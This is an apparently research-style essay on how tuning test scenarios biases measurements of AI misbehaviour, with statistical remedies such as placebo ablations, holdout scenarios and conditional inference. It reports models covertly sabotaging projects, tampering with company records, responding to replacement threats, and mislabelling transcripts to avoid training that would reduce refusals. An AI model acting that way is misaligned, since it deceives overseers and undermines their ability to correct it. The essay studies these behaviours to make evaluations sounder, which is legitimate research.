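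They also found that rephrasing the user's instructions had almost no effect on the failure rate. The rate changed a lot in one environment when they changed how serious an incident had to be before the model should escalate it, and in another when they made a security alert sound theatrical. Wording may therefore matter much more when it changes details of the task than when it only changes the phrasing, and evaluators who are trying to produce failures will mostly change the details.

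The effect of a factor can also differ greatly between finished environments. In one, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as a failure. The three Claude 4.5 models almost never failed there without a goal conflict. When Järviniemi and colleagues dropped this environment and three others whose failures were open to dispute, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. A factor's effect in one environment can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in another, though this result does not show that selection inflated the original estimates.

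### Placebo ablations

An evaluator can use a *placebo ablation* to estimate how far a tuned environment's failure rate falls after any substantial edit. This ablation keeps the threat and changes something that should not matter in theory, such as the company's product, the subject of some emails (an office move instead of a budget), or the writing style of every character's messages. If failures drop sharply after such edits, a similar drop after deleting the threat is weak evidence about the effect of threats.

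Suppose a tuned version fails in 40% of runs. Deleting the threat lowers the rate to 15%, an odds ratio of 3.8. Placebo edits of about the same size lower it to 25%, an odds ratio of 2.0. Dividing 3.8 by 2.0 gives 1.9 as the estimate of the threat's own effect. The tuned version cancels out of this calculation, because 1.9 is the odds ratio between 25% and 15%. The evaluator is comparing two edited versions that have both lost some of the advantage gained from the search.

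One placebo is not enough, because each edit adds new wording with its own effect. With τ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the drop after a single placebo edit has a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the average drop of 0.81. With many placebos, the evaluator can rank the drop from the real ablation among the placebo drops. If deleting the threat were another edit of the same kind, it would have a one in twenty chance of producing the largest drop out of twenty edits.

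Choosing placebo edits of the right size is the hard part. Changing a comma will leave ρ near 1 and make the tuned environment look robust. A large rewrite may change something that affects the model's behaviour, such as how urgent the task seems, so the evaluator will subtract too much. The placebos should change about as much text as the real ablation, in equally prominent places, and someone other than the person who tuned the environment should probably write them.

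Some of the factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied resemble placebos. They told models to put their reasoning between tags with one of eight names, such as "thinking" or "planning", and the choice of name had very little effect. This is reassuring about small edits, but it doesn't measure the drop that follows tuning, because the team varied the tag at random while it edited, so no single name was present throughout the search. A proper test would tune an environment with one tag fixed and change the tag only afterwards. Even then, changing a tag name is a much smaller edit than removing a threat.

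### Tuning against one model

The same formula applies to comparisons between models. Suppose a team tunes an environment against model A and then runs model B in the finished version. If ρ is now the correlation between a version's wording effects on the two models, the search raises the log-odds of failure by an average of τe_K for A and ρτe_K for B. With the same values as before, A would look worse than B by an odds ratio of 2.3 even if both models had the same general tendency to fail.

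Lynch and colleagues call this *adverse selection* and say it biases the model comparisons in their 2026 study. How much it matters depends on which model comes out worse. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models the team mainly tuned against, had by far the highest rate of covert sabotage. Tuning may explain part of Gemini's lead over models the team did not tune against. It is less likely to explain Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.5, the other main target, which never sabotaged the project covertly.

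The fraud scenario gave the opposite result. A founder who is closing his company asks the model to help hide a payment to himself, and the model fails if it tampers with company records. The team did much of its tuning against Opus 4.5, which tampered in 2 of 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 tampered in all 20 and Grok 4.3 in 19. Tuning against Opus 4.5 should have raised its tampering rate relative to the other two models, so adverse selection is not a good explanation for this gap.

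A team can also introduce selection through the material it shows to every model. In another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, models labelled transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt included a warning that this label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 11.1%. The team had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend and had not searched equally for values that other models tend to defend, so it warns that the lower rates don't show that other developers' models would avoid this kind of mislabelling in other cases.

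Researchers met this problem earlier in tests of language understanding. As models approached perfect scores, test designers began to keep only the questions that a chosen model, the adversary, got wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, applied this kind of filter to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

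The filtered questions were harder for almost every model, but hardest for the adversary, the model used to filter them. When Phang and colleagues tested a separately trained copy of the adversary, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Training a new copy didn't remove the bias because the copy shared the original's weaknesses, just as fresh runs of a tuned environment share its wording.

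Phang and colleagues also examined a dataset of questions that people had written to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. Lack of ability alone would only lower a model's score to about chance, but the writers had also collected RoBERTa-Large's particular mistakes. This evidence is more limited because the human-written datasets used only two of the 18 models as adversaries.

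Filtering with stronger adversaries also kept more of the questions that human annotators had disagreed on. A search for misbehaviour can likewise end with cases where it is debatable whether the model did anything wrong. In the chip-purchase environment, for instance, models often counted as failing because they asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

### When the bias shrinks or reverses

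Selecting among versions of an evaluation inflates a factor's effect when the team searches with that factor present and the factor raises failures. Other kinds of search can hide or reverse the inflation.

Failure rates near 100% leave little room for any effect to show. Suppose a threat has no general effect and the team picks the best of twelve versions, as before. If the average version fails in 27% of runs, deleting the threat from the selected version seems to lower its failure rate from 65% to 45%. If the average version already fails in 95% of runs, the rate falls only from 99.0% to 97.7%, which 100 runs on each side would probably not detect. Selection also weakens near 100%, because several versions may fail in every run of a small batch and the team can't tell which has the highest failure rate.

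A genuine effect is hard to see when nearly every run already fails. An odds ratio of 4 raises a failure rate from 20% to 50%, but from 98% only to 99.5%. In an environment where models review transcripts for cheating, Llama 3.3 70B failed in 7,107 of 7,118 runs in the data of Järviniemi and colleagues. Many models failed in this environment because they hadn't read all the transcripts, and a threat can add little to a failure rate that confusion has already brought close to 100%. More generally, if tuning adds a second cause that is sufficient by itself, deleting the first will change nothing, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the first had no effect.

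The bias reverses if the team tunes the version without the threat until it fails and adds the threat afterwards. The search then raises u₀ more than u₁, and the measured effect averages c − (1 − ρ)τe_K. With the same illustrative values, a threat with no effect would appear to cut the odds of failure by more than half.

This reversal can make a safeguard look effective even if it does nothing in general. An evaluator who wants to test a warning such as "do not deceive your users" will usually tune the environment without it, since the warning might suppress the failures. Adding the warning then changes the text that the search had selected, so the failure rate drops for the same reason as when someone deletes a threat. Järviniemi and colleagues expected a bias in this direction for settings they rarely sampled while tuning, and each of their three instructions to avoid unwanted or misaligned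 actions appeared in only 5% of runs. They judged their sampling balanced enough that this was not a major limitation.

A team can also inflate the threat's effect by rewriting the control, the version without the threat, until it stops failing, which pushes u₀ down. The largest bias comes from trying several environments, ablating each one, and reporting the one with the biggest gap. The team is then selecting directly on u₁ − u₀, which has a standard deviation of τ√(2(1 − ρ)), so the inflation is e_K times that. With twelve environments and the same values of τ and ρ, a factor with no general effect would show an odds ratio of about 5.1.

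### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem in brain imaging. Functional MRI (fMRI) records activity at around 100,000 points in the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually pick out a region for closer study. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 42% of them, researchers had used the same data to select part of the recordings and to run a test that was not independent of that selection. Another 14% gave too little information to tell.

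Using the same data for selection and testing can greatly distort results. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was alive or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all the data, then tried to work out from brain activity which judgement a person was making. They succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels with separate data, accuracy on the judgement fell to the 50% expected from guessing, though they could still identify the type of object about 75% of the time. The original analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect for object type and produced a false one for judgement.

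Careful statistics during the selection did not prevent this. In simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region respond equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They found the region by comparing A with D, using a strict correction for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, four times as often as it should have been.

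Their main remedy is to select with one set of data and test with another. This works because the distortion they describe comes from noise. Some voxels enter the region because of chance fluctuations that don't recur in new data. They note that selection driven only by true effects would cause no distortion. That is true for a claim about the selected voxels, but an evaluator usually wants to make a claim about threats in general. Selecting a version for its wording effect, which is a true effect, distorts that general claim even if the data contain no noise.

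Kriegeskorte and colleagues also treat the choice of stimuli as given. They say a researcher's hypothesis may decide which conditions appear in a graph but should not affect the height of the bars. An evaluator who tunes an environment chooses the stimulus according to the height of its bar, and splitting the runs into two halves does not correct for that choice.

Separate work examines the choice of stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed a study in which 111 people looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. The standard analysis treats these stimuli as the only ones of interest. It showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded far more to faces than to shapes, with an estimate 26 times its standard deviation. Treating the stimuli as a sample from all the faces and shapes the researchers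 could have used reduced that ratio to 2.8. For the difference between angry and fearful faces, the ratio fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

Adding participants makes this error worse, because the result looks more certain under the standard analysis even though the number of faces stays the same. Westfall and colleagues write that with very few stimuli, a significant result may be impossible to obtain "no matter how many thousands of subjects" take part. Using more stimuli helps. Their correction reduced the average result by only 4% in a task that drew on over 7,000 arithmetic problems, but by 45% in a task that gave nearly everyone the same six language items. The problem persists in brain imaging. *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* applied a similar correction to scans of people watching eight films, and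 most of the effects it found remained specific to one film.

Runs in an AI evaluation correspond to the participants in the face study, and environments correspond to the faces. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a statistical model that would treat a large sample from one environment as a single data point about a model's general sensitivity to a factor. They did not use it, because eleven environments were too few to give precise answers. Nobody had chosen the faces for the response they produced, so the corrected analysis left the average responses about the same and only widened the uncertainty. In a tuned environment, the average itself is too high, so a wider interval would still be centred on an inflated estimate.

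## How much of the problem does fresh data solve?

*Sample splitting* means choosing with one part of the data and measuring with another, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated what happens without it. They measured several candidates with some noise, picked the highest and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. When all the candidates had the same true value, the interval contained that value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was clearly the best, the interval contained the winner's true value 89% of the time, because noise then hardly affected the choice.

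Most researchers have a fixed dataset, so splitting it leaves less data for each analysis. An AI evaluator can collect more runs instead, as long as the model is still available. But tuning selects more than the runs, so the evaluator has to decide what else should be new.

### What to hold back

Suppose a team tunes an environment that contains a threat of replacement, and then wants to know how much the threat matters. The claims the team can make depend on what it kept out of the tuning.

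| New at the measuring stage | Bias this removes | Claim about the threat's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the chosen version | Luck in the discovery batch | Holds in this version |
| Configurations | Dependence on the other factor settings used in tuning | Holds in this version, averaged over those settings |
| Independently written versions | Luck in the wording | Holds for this plot, however someone words it |
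| Scenarios | Luck in the wording and the plot | Holds across the kind of scenarios these authors write |
| Models | Quirks of the model used in tuning | Holds for other models in this version |

New configurations help if, for example, the team tuned only with human review switched off. The threat might matter only in that setting, and measuring its effect with review switched on would reveal this. However, all configurations of a version share most of their text, so if its wording happened to inflate the effect, most of that inflation will carry over to the new configurations.

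To remove luck in the wording, someone has to write new text. A second author could write a new inbox from the plot and a definition of the threat, without seeing the tuned emails. New scenarios would also remove any luck in the choice of plot.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, advised evaluators to improve an agent on a development set of tasks and then score it on a separate test set. A much higher development score was a warning sign of overfitting, meaning that the improvements worked mainly on the tasks the team had practised on. METR still let evaluators repair "spurious" failures during the final test, such as a bug that cut off the instructions. The same exception would be risky in a misbehaviour test, because a team that adjusts a held-out scenario whenever the model seems to misread it is tuning that scenario.

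First drafts of new scenarios also rarely produce failures, which is the problem that made tuning necessary. If a team writes 30 new scenarios and keeps only the six in which the model fails under threat, it has again selected versions by their results, even though it edited none of them. It can avoid this by keeping all 30. The scenarios without failures provide little information about the odds ratio, but they count fully towards the average difference in percentage points. The team can also apply general lessons from tuning, such as setting a tighter deadline, to every new scenario before seeing any results.

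New scenarios are still needed when testing on a new model, because some wording affects most models and part of the inflation carries over. In the earlier illustration, a threat with no general effect showed an odds ratio of 2.3 after a search through twelve versions. If the wording effects on the old and new models have a correlation of 0.5, the threat will still show an odds ratio of about 1.5 on the new model.

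### What rare failures cost

Even fresh runs of a single version become expensive when failures are rare. To estimate a failure rate p to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

runs. For a 2% rate and a margin of one percentage point, this comes to about 750.

An ablation compares two rates, p₁ with the factor and p₀ without it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

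n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

runs. Telling 4% from 2% takes about 1,140 runs per condition, while telling 20% from 10% takes about 200. An evaluator who removes a threat and sees 0 failures in 20 runs can't rule out a rate near 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

More runs also don't correct mistakes by the language model that scores the transcripts. Suppose the true misbehaviour rates are 4% and 2%, and the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. With more runs, the measured rates will approach 5% and 3%, giving an odds ratio of about 1.7 instead of 2.0.

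### Dividing a budget between search and measurement

Every run spent on finding a good version is unavailable for measuring the effect. Xu and colleagues study this trade-off for experiments that compare two treatments with a control, pick the better treatment and then estimate its effect. They choose the group sizes to minimise

(gap between the treatments)² × (chance of picking the worse one) + (average variance of the final estimate)

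Choosing the better treatment requires groups of fairly similar size, while a precise estimate requires more people in the better treatment's group. The design is a compromise between the two, and puts more weight on choosing correctly when the treatments differ a lot.

An evaluator who studies the causes of a failure has less reason to use many runs on the search, because any version that fails often enough to measure will do for the ablation, even if another fails more often. Suppose the team has 1,000 runs and twelve versions. With 20 runs per version, the search takes 240 runs and leaves 380 for each side of the ablation. With 50 runs per version, it takes 600 and leaves 200. If the true failure rates are 30% with the threat and 15% without it, the odds ratio is 2.4. Its 95% interval would typically run from 1.7 to 3.5 after the smaller search and from 1.5 to 4.0 after the larger one.

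The expensive search can also make the bias worse, because larger discovery batches reduce selection on noise but strengthen selection on versions.

For a claim about threats in general, the evaluator must also divide the runs among scenarios. The variance of the average effect on the log-odds scale is roughly

(s² + v/n) / S

where S is the number of scenarios, s is the standard deviation of the true effect across them, n is the number of runs per condition in each scenario, and v/n is the sampling variance within one scenario. The illustrative values for wording effects used earlier make s equal to 1, and v is about 9.5 when failure rates are near 30%.

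| Scenarios | Runs per condition in each | Total runs | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 1,600 | Estimate divided or multiplied by 2.1 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 160,000 | Estimate divided or multiplied by 2.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | Estimate divided or multiplied by 1.5 |

With eight scenarios, a hundred times as many runs barely narrows the interval. Spreading the original 1,600 runs over 40 scenarios narrows it considerably.

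Good scenarios are much harder to produce than runs. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs, but from only eleven environments, three of which were variations on the same Slack assistant. They found it difficult to design environments in which all twelve factors made sense, which they consider the biggest obstacle to adding more distinct ones. They suggest letting language models simulate environments, which would be much cheaper but possibly of lower quality. Scenarios from one language model may also resemble each other, in which case 40 of them would contain less information than assumed in the table.

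### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate form of splitting for a related problem. Developers often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the score of the best one, which is likely to be too high. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

1. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts. In the main experiments it held ten or six, depending on the search method.
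2. The developer scores every candidate on a separate pool of questions that the search never used.
3. SIREN randomly divides this pool into a scoring half and a held-out half, and repeats the division ten times.
4. In each division, the scoring half determines a weight for every candidate. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/T), where T controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. This is *soft selection*, as opposed to giving all the weight to the winner.
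5. SIREN applies these weights to the scores in the held-out half and averages the results over the ten divisions.
6. A *multiplier bootstrap* supplies the confidence interval. SIREN calculates how much each question moved the estimate, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. It multiplies these contributions, measured from their average, by random numbers from a normal distribution and adds them up. The spread of 2,000 such sums gives the width of the interval, without any need to repeat the search.

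Soft selection matters when two candidates are nearly tied, because a small change in the data can then switch the winner, and the usual interval formula doesn't account for that. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals computed after picking a single winner contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time. With soft selection, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

Other simulations measured the winner's curse directly, using equally good candidates that each answered 500 questions. The best observed score was too high by 1.5 percentage points with three candidates and by 4.0 with fifty, while SIREN's error stayed within 0.3 points. With fifty candidates, an ordinary 95% interval around the best score contained the true score in only 49.3% of trials. A developer who tried fifty prompts also outscored one who tried three in 94% of comparisons, although their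 systems were equally good.

The results on real models need more careful reading. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two search methods and four budgets, giving 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget. The best observed score differed from a common reference by 1.85 percentage points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24.

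Most of that gap arises because the reference used SIREN's own soft rule. In these experiments T was 1, so a prompt that scored 40% got only about 11% more weight than one that scored 30%. The soft rule therefore gives roughly the average score of the shortlist, which is lower than the best score on it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best observed score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

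By the same standard, a single split into two halves had an average error of 1.28 points and was right in only 126 cases. With at most ten candidates and more than a thousand questions, there was little winner's curse to remove, so giving up half the data added more error than the split removed. Misbehaviour tests are closer to the simulation with fifty candidates, since teams may compare a dozen drafts on 20 runs each.

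### Adapting SIREN to misbehaviour tests

SIREN treats questions as the independent units. A general claim about misbehaviour would need scenarios as the independent units, so a thousand runs of the blackmail story would count as repeated answers to one question. In an experiment where one model answered each question ten times per prompt, Zhang and colleagues correctly kept all answers to a question together in the bootstrap, and their 95% intervals contained the target 95.05% of the time.

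The candidates would also have to change, because a tuned email from a fictional executive fits only one story, whereas a prompt can be applied to any mathematics question. The shortlist would therefore consist of editing recipes that work in any scenario, such as "state the threat in the first message and set a deadline of one hour". Each recipe's failure rate on the scoring scenarios would determine its weight, and the held-out scenarios would be used to measure how much the failure rate differs with and without the threat. SIREN uses the same kind of score in both halves, so its mathematics would need a small extension.

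A larger obstacle is the small number of scenarios. SIREN's guarantee applies to large pools of questions, and the smallest pool in its simulations had 100. The intervals were reliable at that size, but with ten candidates they were about 13 percentage points wide on average. Splitting the eleven environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built would leave only five or six in each half.

The guarantee also covers only the shortlist frozen at the end of the search, not what another round of tuning would have found. Zhang and colleagues examined this by repeating one search with five development samples and two random seeds for each. The original run's soft rule and the average prompt from the repeated searches differed by 0.47 points, but the interval ran from −2.98 to 1.89, too wide to conclude that the two agree to within a point. Repeating a search is possible when software does the tuning,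 but a team that edited a story by hand would have to find other people to start again from the same first draft.

### Editing again after seeing the held-out results

Held-out data lose their value if the team looks at them and then resumes editing. If the data are runs, the team can collect a fresh batch for the new version, but this works only if they report that batch whatever it contains. Suppose a threat has no effect in any version, and the team keeps editing and repeating the ablation until the result is significant. Each attempt has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the expected direction, so ten attempts have a 22% chance of producing at least one.

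Held-out scenarios are harder to replace than runs. Once a team changes its recipe because of the results on those scenarios, the scenarios become part of the search, even if every later run on them is new.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly this kind of reuse can mislead. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. They then built a classifier from 500 variables that appeared related to the labels in both the training and held-out data. Its accuracy was over 63% on both datasets but 50% on new data.

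The *reusable holdout* method puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst asks about a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, the algorithm compares its values in the training and held-out data. If they are close, the algorithm returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out value with some noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning values.

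This protects the held-out data because the analyst can overfit only to information that is revealed about it. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them expose a mismatch. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the method can handle only quadratically many bad hypotheses.

A scenario-based test has far too few data points for the formal guarantee. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 5.7 million held-out data points to keep 20 answers within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of five mismatches. They write that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment prevented overfitting with 10,000 points, but that is still far more scenarios than any team is likely to write. Tuning would also use up the budget quickly, because an edit that exploits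 one story's wording will often fail in other stories.

In a simpler and more practical version, someone outside the team keeps the held-out scenarios and tells the team only whether each recipe passed. Before the fifth check, the team has heard four answers, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 possible histories, each leading to one particular next recipe. If a bad recipe chosen in advance would pass with probability 1%, the chance that the fifth recipe is bad and passes is at most 16%. If the team must stop after a second failed check, only five histories remain and the limit is 5%. The bound is loose, but it gives a reason to report as little as possible and to limit the number of attempts. Showing the team the held-out transcripts would reveal much more than a yes or no.

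### Splitting a single outcome

Statisticians can also split a single observation into two parts, using one for choosing and the other for measuring. In *data thinning*, the two parts are independent and together determine the original. For a count of failures, thinning is the same as ordinary data splitting. If 6 of 20 runs failed, thinning the count amounts to randomly dividing the 20 outcomes into two groups.

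Thinning a single yes/no outcome would be something new, but *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that it is impossible. The paper first shows that the two parts would have to add up to the outcome. Two independent quantities that each take at least two values have at least three possible sums, but a run has only two possible outcomes, failure or no failure.

*Data fission*, which *Data fission* (2021) introduced, allows the two parts to depend on each other. For a yes/no outcome, the evaluator makes a noisy copy by flipping each result with a known probability ε. The evaluator uses only the copy to choose a version, then analyses the original results while accounting for what the copy revealed. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, found that an earlier analysis of this kind produced too many false positives because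 it ignored the copy at the measuring stage. Given the copy, the log-odds of failure shift by a known amount:

log-odds of failure given the copy = original log-odds ± ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The sign is plus if the copy records a failure and minus if it doesn't. Adding this shift to an ordinary logistic regression corrected the problem. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true values 94% to 95% of the time.

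Fission is useful when nobody can collect more data, but an evaluator can usually run the model again. It also works poorly for rare failures. If the true failure rate is 2% and each result is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, about 21% of runs appear as failures in the noisy copy, and fewer than one in thirteen of those are real. Flipping fewer results makes the copy more useful for choosing a version but leaves less information for measuring that version's failure rate. Evaluators also tune by reading transcripts, which show them whether the model failed even when the result is flipped in the noisy copy.

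## Can the estimate be corrected by conditioning on how the environment was chosen?

Sample splitting throws away the discovery batch, but *conditional inference* uses it, comparing the observed result only with other results that would also have led the evaluator to keep the version. If a team keeps only versions with at least two failures in 20 runs, two failures in a kept version are unsurprising even if its true failure rate is very low.

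Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) state the principle in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In one of their examples, researchers measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, but test only those whose estimates are more than 1 away from zero. When the true value of a tested quantity is zero, an ordinary 5% test gives a false positive about 16% of the time. Raising the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 brings this rate back to 5%.

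### Two or more failures in twenty runs

Suppose an evaluator runs each version n times and stops at the first one with at least c failures. The search stops at version K, which has x failures. Let Xⱼ be the number of failures in version j. The probability of this outcome is

P(X₁ < c) × … × P(Xₖ₋₁ < c) × P(Xₖ = x)

with k = K. The probability that the search stops at version K with any number of failures is

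P(X₁ < c) × … × P(Xₖ₋₁ < c) × P(Xₖ ≥ c)

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels every term for the earlier versions. What remains is a *truncated binomial* distribution:

P(x failures, given that the version passed) = C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ / P(X ≥ c)

Here p is the true failure rate of version K. The formula is the same whether K was the second draft or the fortieth. It holds even though the team wrote version K in response to earlier results, because those results may have influenced p but not the luck in the new batch.

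The best estimate is the value of p that makes the observed count most probable. For this distribution, it is the p at which passing batches contain x failures on average. With n = 20 and c = 2, that average is

20p[1 − (1 − p)¹⁹] / [1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹]

Passing batches average three failures when p is about 11.4%, so a batch with three failures gives an estimate of 11.4% instead of 15%. A batch with two failures gives an estimate of zero, because passing batches average more than two failures at every positive p and the average approaches two only as p approaches zero.

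| Failures in 20 runs | Observed rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional estimate | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.2% to 32% | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 15% | 3.2% to 38% | 11.4% | 0.4% to 38% |
| 4 | 20% | 5.7% to 44% | 18.5% | 3.2% to 44% |
| 5 | 25% | 8.7% to 49% | 24.4% | 6.9% to 49% |

Both sets of intervals use exact binomial probabilities. Conditioning hardly changes the upper limits, because a version with a high failure rate would almost always pass and would usually show more failures than were observed. It reduces the lower limits, because a version with a low failure rate can pass only by luck, and when it does, it usually has two or three failures. By five failures, the correction is small.

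An estimate of zero means that, given the filter, two failures fit a rate close to zero better than any higher rate. The true rate can't be exactly zero, because the version has failed twice. If the true rate is 2%, 88% of passing batches have exactly two failures and give an estimate of zero. Most of the others give 11.4%. The average estimate is 1.4%, much closer to the true rate than the uncorrected 10.6%, although no single search gives an estimate near 2%. The corrected intervals are more useful than the estimates here, because they contain the true rate in 99% of passing batches, whereas the Wilson intervals for the same batches never do.

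### Correcting the effect of an ablation

Suppose the version that passed had 3 failures in 20 runs. The evaluator deletes the threat and collects 200 fresh runs, of which 4 fail. Only the version with the threat had to pass a filter, so only its part of the likelihood needs a correction:

[C(20, 3) p₁³(1 − p₁)¹⁷ / P(X ≥ 2)] × [C(200, 4) p₀⁴(1 − p₀)¹⁹⁶]

The estimated failure rates are now 11.4% with the threat (p₁) and 2% without it (p₀), and the odds ratio falls from 8.6 to 6.3.

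The significance test changes much more. Fithian and colleagues apply what they call a selective Fisher's exact test to a clinical trial that compares the best of several heart drugs with a placebo. The structure is the same because the drug was chosen for its result and the placebo was not. The ordinary test fixes the total at 7 failures in 220 runs. If the threat made no difference, there would be a 1.8% chance of finding three or more of those failures among the 20 discovery runs. The selective test is limited to cases in which the discovery batch has at least two failures, since the evaluator would have discarded any other batch, and this raises the chance to 14%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio widens from 1.15–55 to 0.17–55, so the data no longer rule out that the threat has no effect.

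Geneticists have used conditional likelihoods for odds ratios since the 2000s, among them Zhong and Prentice (2008), in *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*. Their filter is the significance cutoff, so it acts on the effect itself. Let b be the estimated log odds ratio, s its standard error, β the true value and z the cutoff. The likelihood, which *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* writes out, is

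φ((b − β)/s) / s, divided by Φ(β/s − z) + Φ(−β/s − z)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The divisor is the probability that the estimate passes the cutoff in either direction.

This form suits a team that reports an ablation only if it is significant. If the estimated odds ratio is 4 and its logarithm lies 2.2 standard errors from zero, just past the usual cutoff of 1.96, the corrected odds ratio is about 1.5. If the logarithm lies four standard errors from zero, the corrected value is 3.9. In simulations by Zhong and Prentice, intervals corrected in this way had close to the intended coverage, even for effects that the study had little power to detect. They also tried weighted averages of the corrected and uncorrected estimates.

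The method in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans* (2008) needs only a published estimate and its standard error, so a reader could apply it to another team's ablation without the raw data. The reader would still have to know which results that team would have left out.

### Data carving

Now suppose the evaluator keeps the threat and runs the same version another 200 times, with 4 failures. There are three ways to estimate its failure rate:

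- Pooling everything gives 7/220 = 3.2%, which includes the luck of the discovery batch.
- Using only the fresh runs gives 4/200 = 2.0%, which wastes the discovery batch.
- *Data carving* uses all 220 runs but conditions on the discovery batch having passed, and gives about 2.4%.

The carved estimate maximises p⁷(1 − p)²¹³ / P(X ≥ 2), where X is the number of failures in a batch of 20.

Fithian and colleagues, who introduced data carving, point out that sample splitting is also a form of conditioning. It conditions on everything in the discovery data, although the evaluator's decision depended only on whether the count reached two. They prove that tests based on splitting are usually *inadmissible*, meaning that another test with the same error rate is at least as powerful in every case and more powerful in some. In one simulation, they used 75 of 100 observations to choose variables for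 a regression. When the chosen variables included all those that mattered, splitting detected their effects 47% of the time and carving 97%.

An evaluator will usually gain far less, because fresh runs cost little and discovery batches are small. In the example above, carving gives a 95% interval of 0.8% to 5.5%, and the fresh runs alone give 0.5% to 5.0%. The discovery batch only just passed, so conditioning leaves little information in it. Carving is worthwhile when runs are expensive, or when the developer has withdrawn the model after only a few fresh runs.

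Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, developed a similar method that combines data from a genome scan and its replication study. The resulting estimate is unbiased and more precise than one from the replication alone. The method also tolerates some error in the significance threshold, which would help evaluators who only roughly remember their criterion for keeping a version of the environment.

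### Choosing the best of several versions

The calculation changes if the team tries a fixed number of versions and keeps the one with the most failures. The kept version then has to beat the runner-up's result, which varies by chance. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) treats the runner-up's observed result as fixed. If the estimates are normally distributed, the kept version's estimate then follows a normal distribution with all values below the runner-up's result removed.

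The width of the resulting interval depends heavily on the winner's lead. The limits below assume independent estimates with equal standard errors.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Lower 95% limit | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 2.0 standard errors below the estimate | 2.0 above |
| 1 standard error | 3.9 below | 1.9 above |
| 0.1 standard errors | 37 below | 1.0 above |

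When the top two versions have similar failure counts, the selected version's true failure rate could be barely higher than the runner-up's or far lower than its observed rate, and the small lead doesn't show which. Small leads are usual when each version is run only a few times. Suppose the selected version fails in 9 of 20 runs and the runner-up in 8, and the team would have kept searching after a tie. The selected version needed at least nine failures and had exactly nine, so the conditional estimate of its failure rate is zero, with an interval from 0% to 67%, which is little help in judging a version that failed in almost half its runs.

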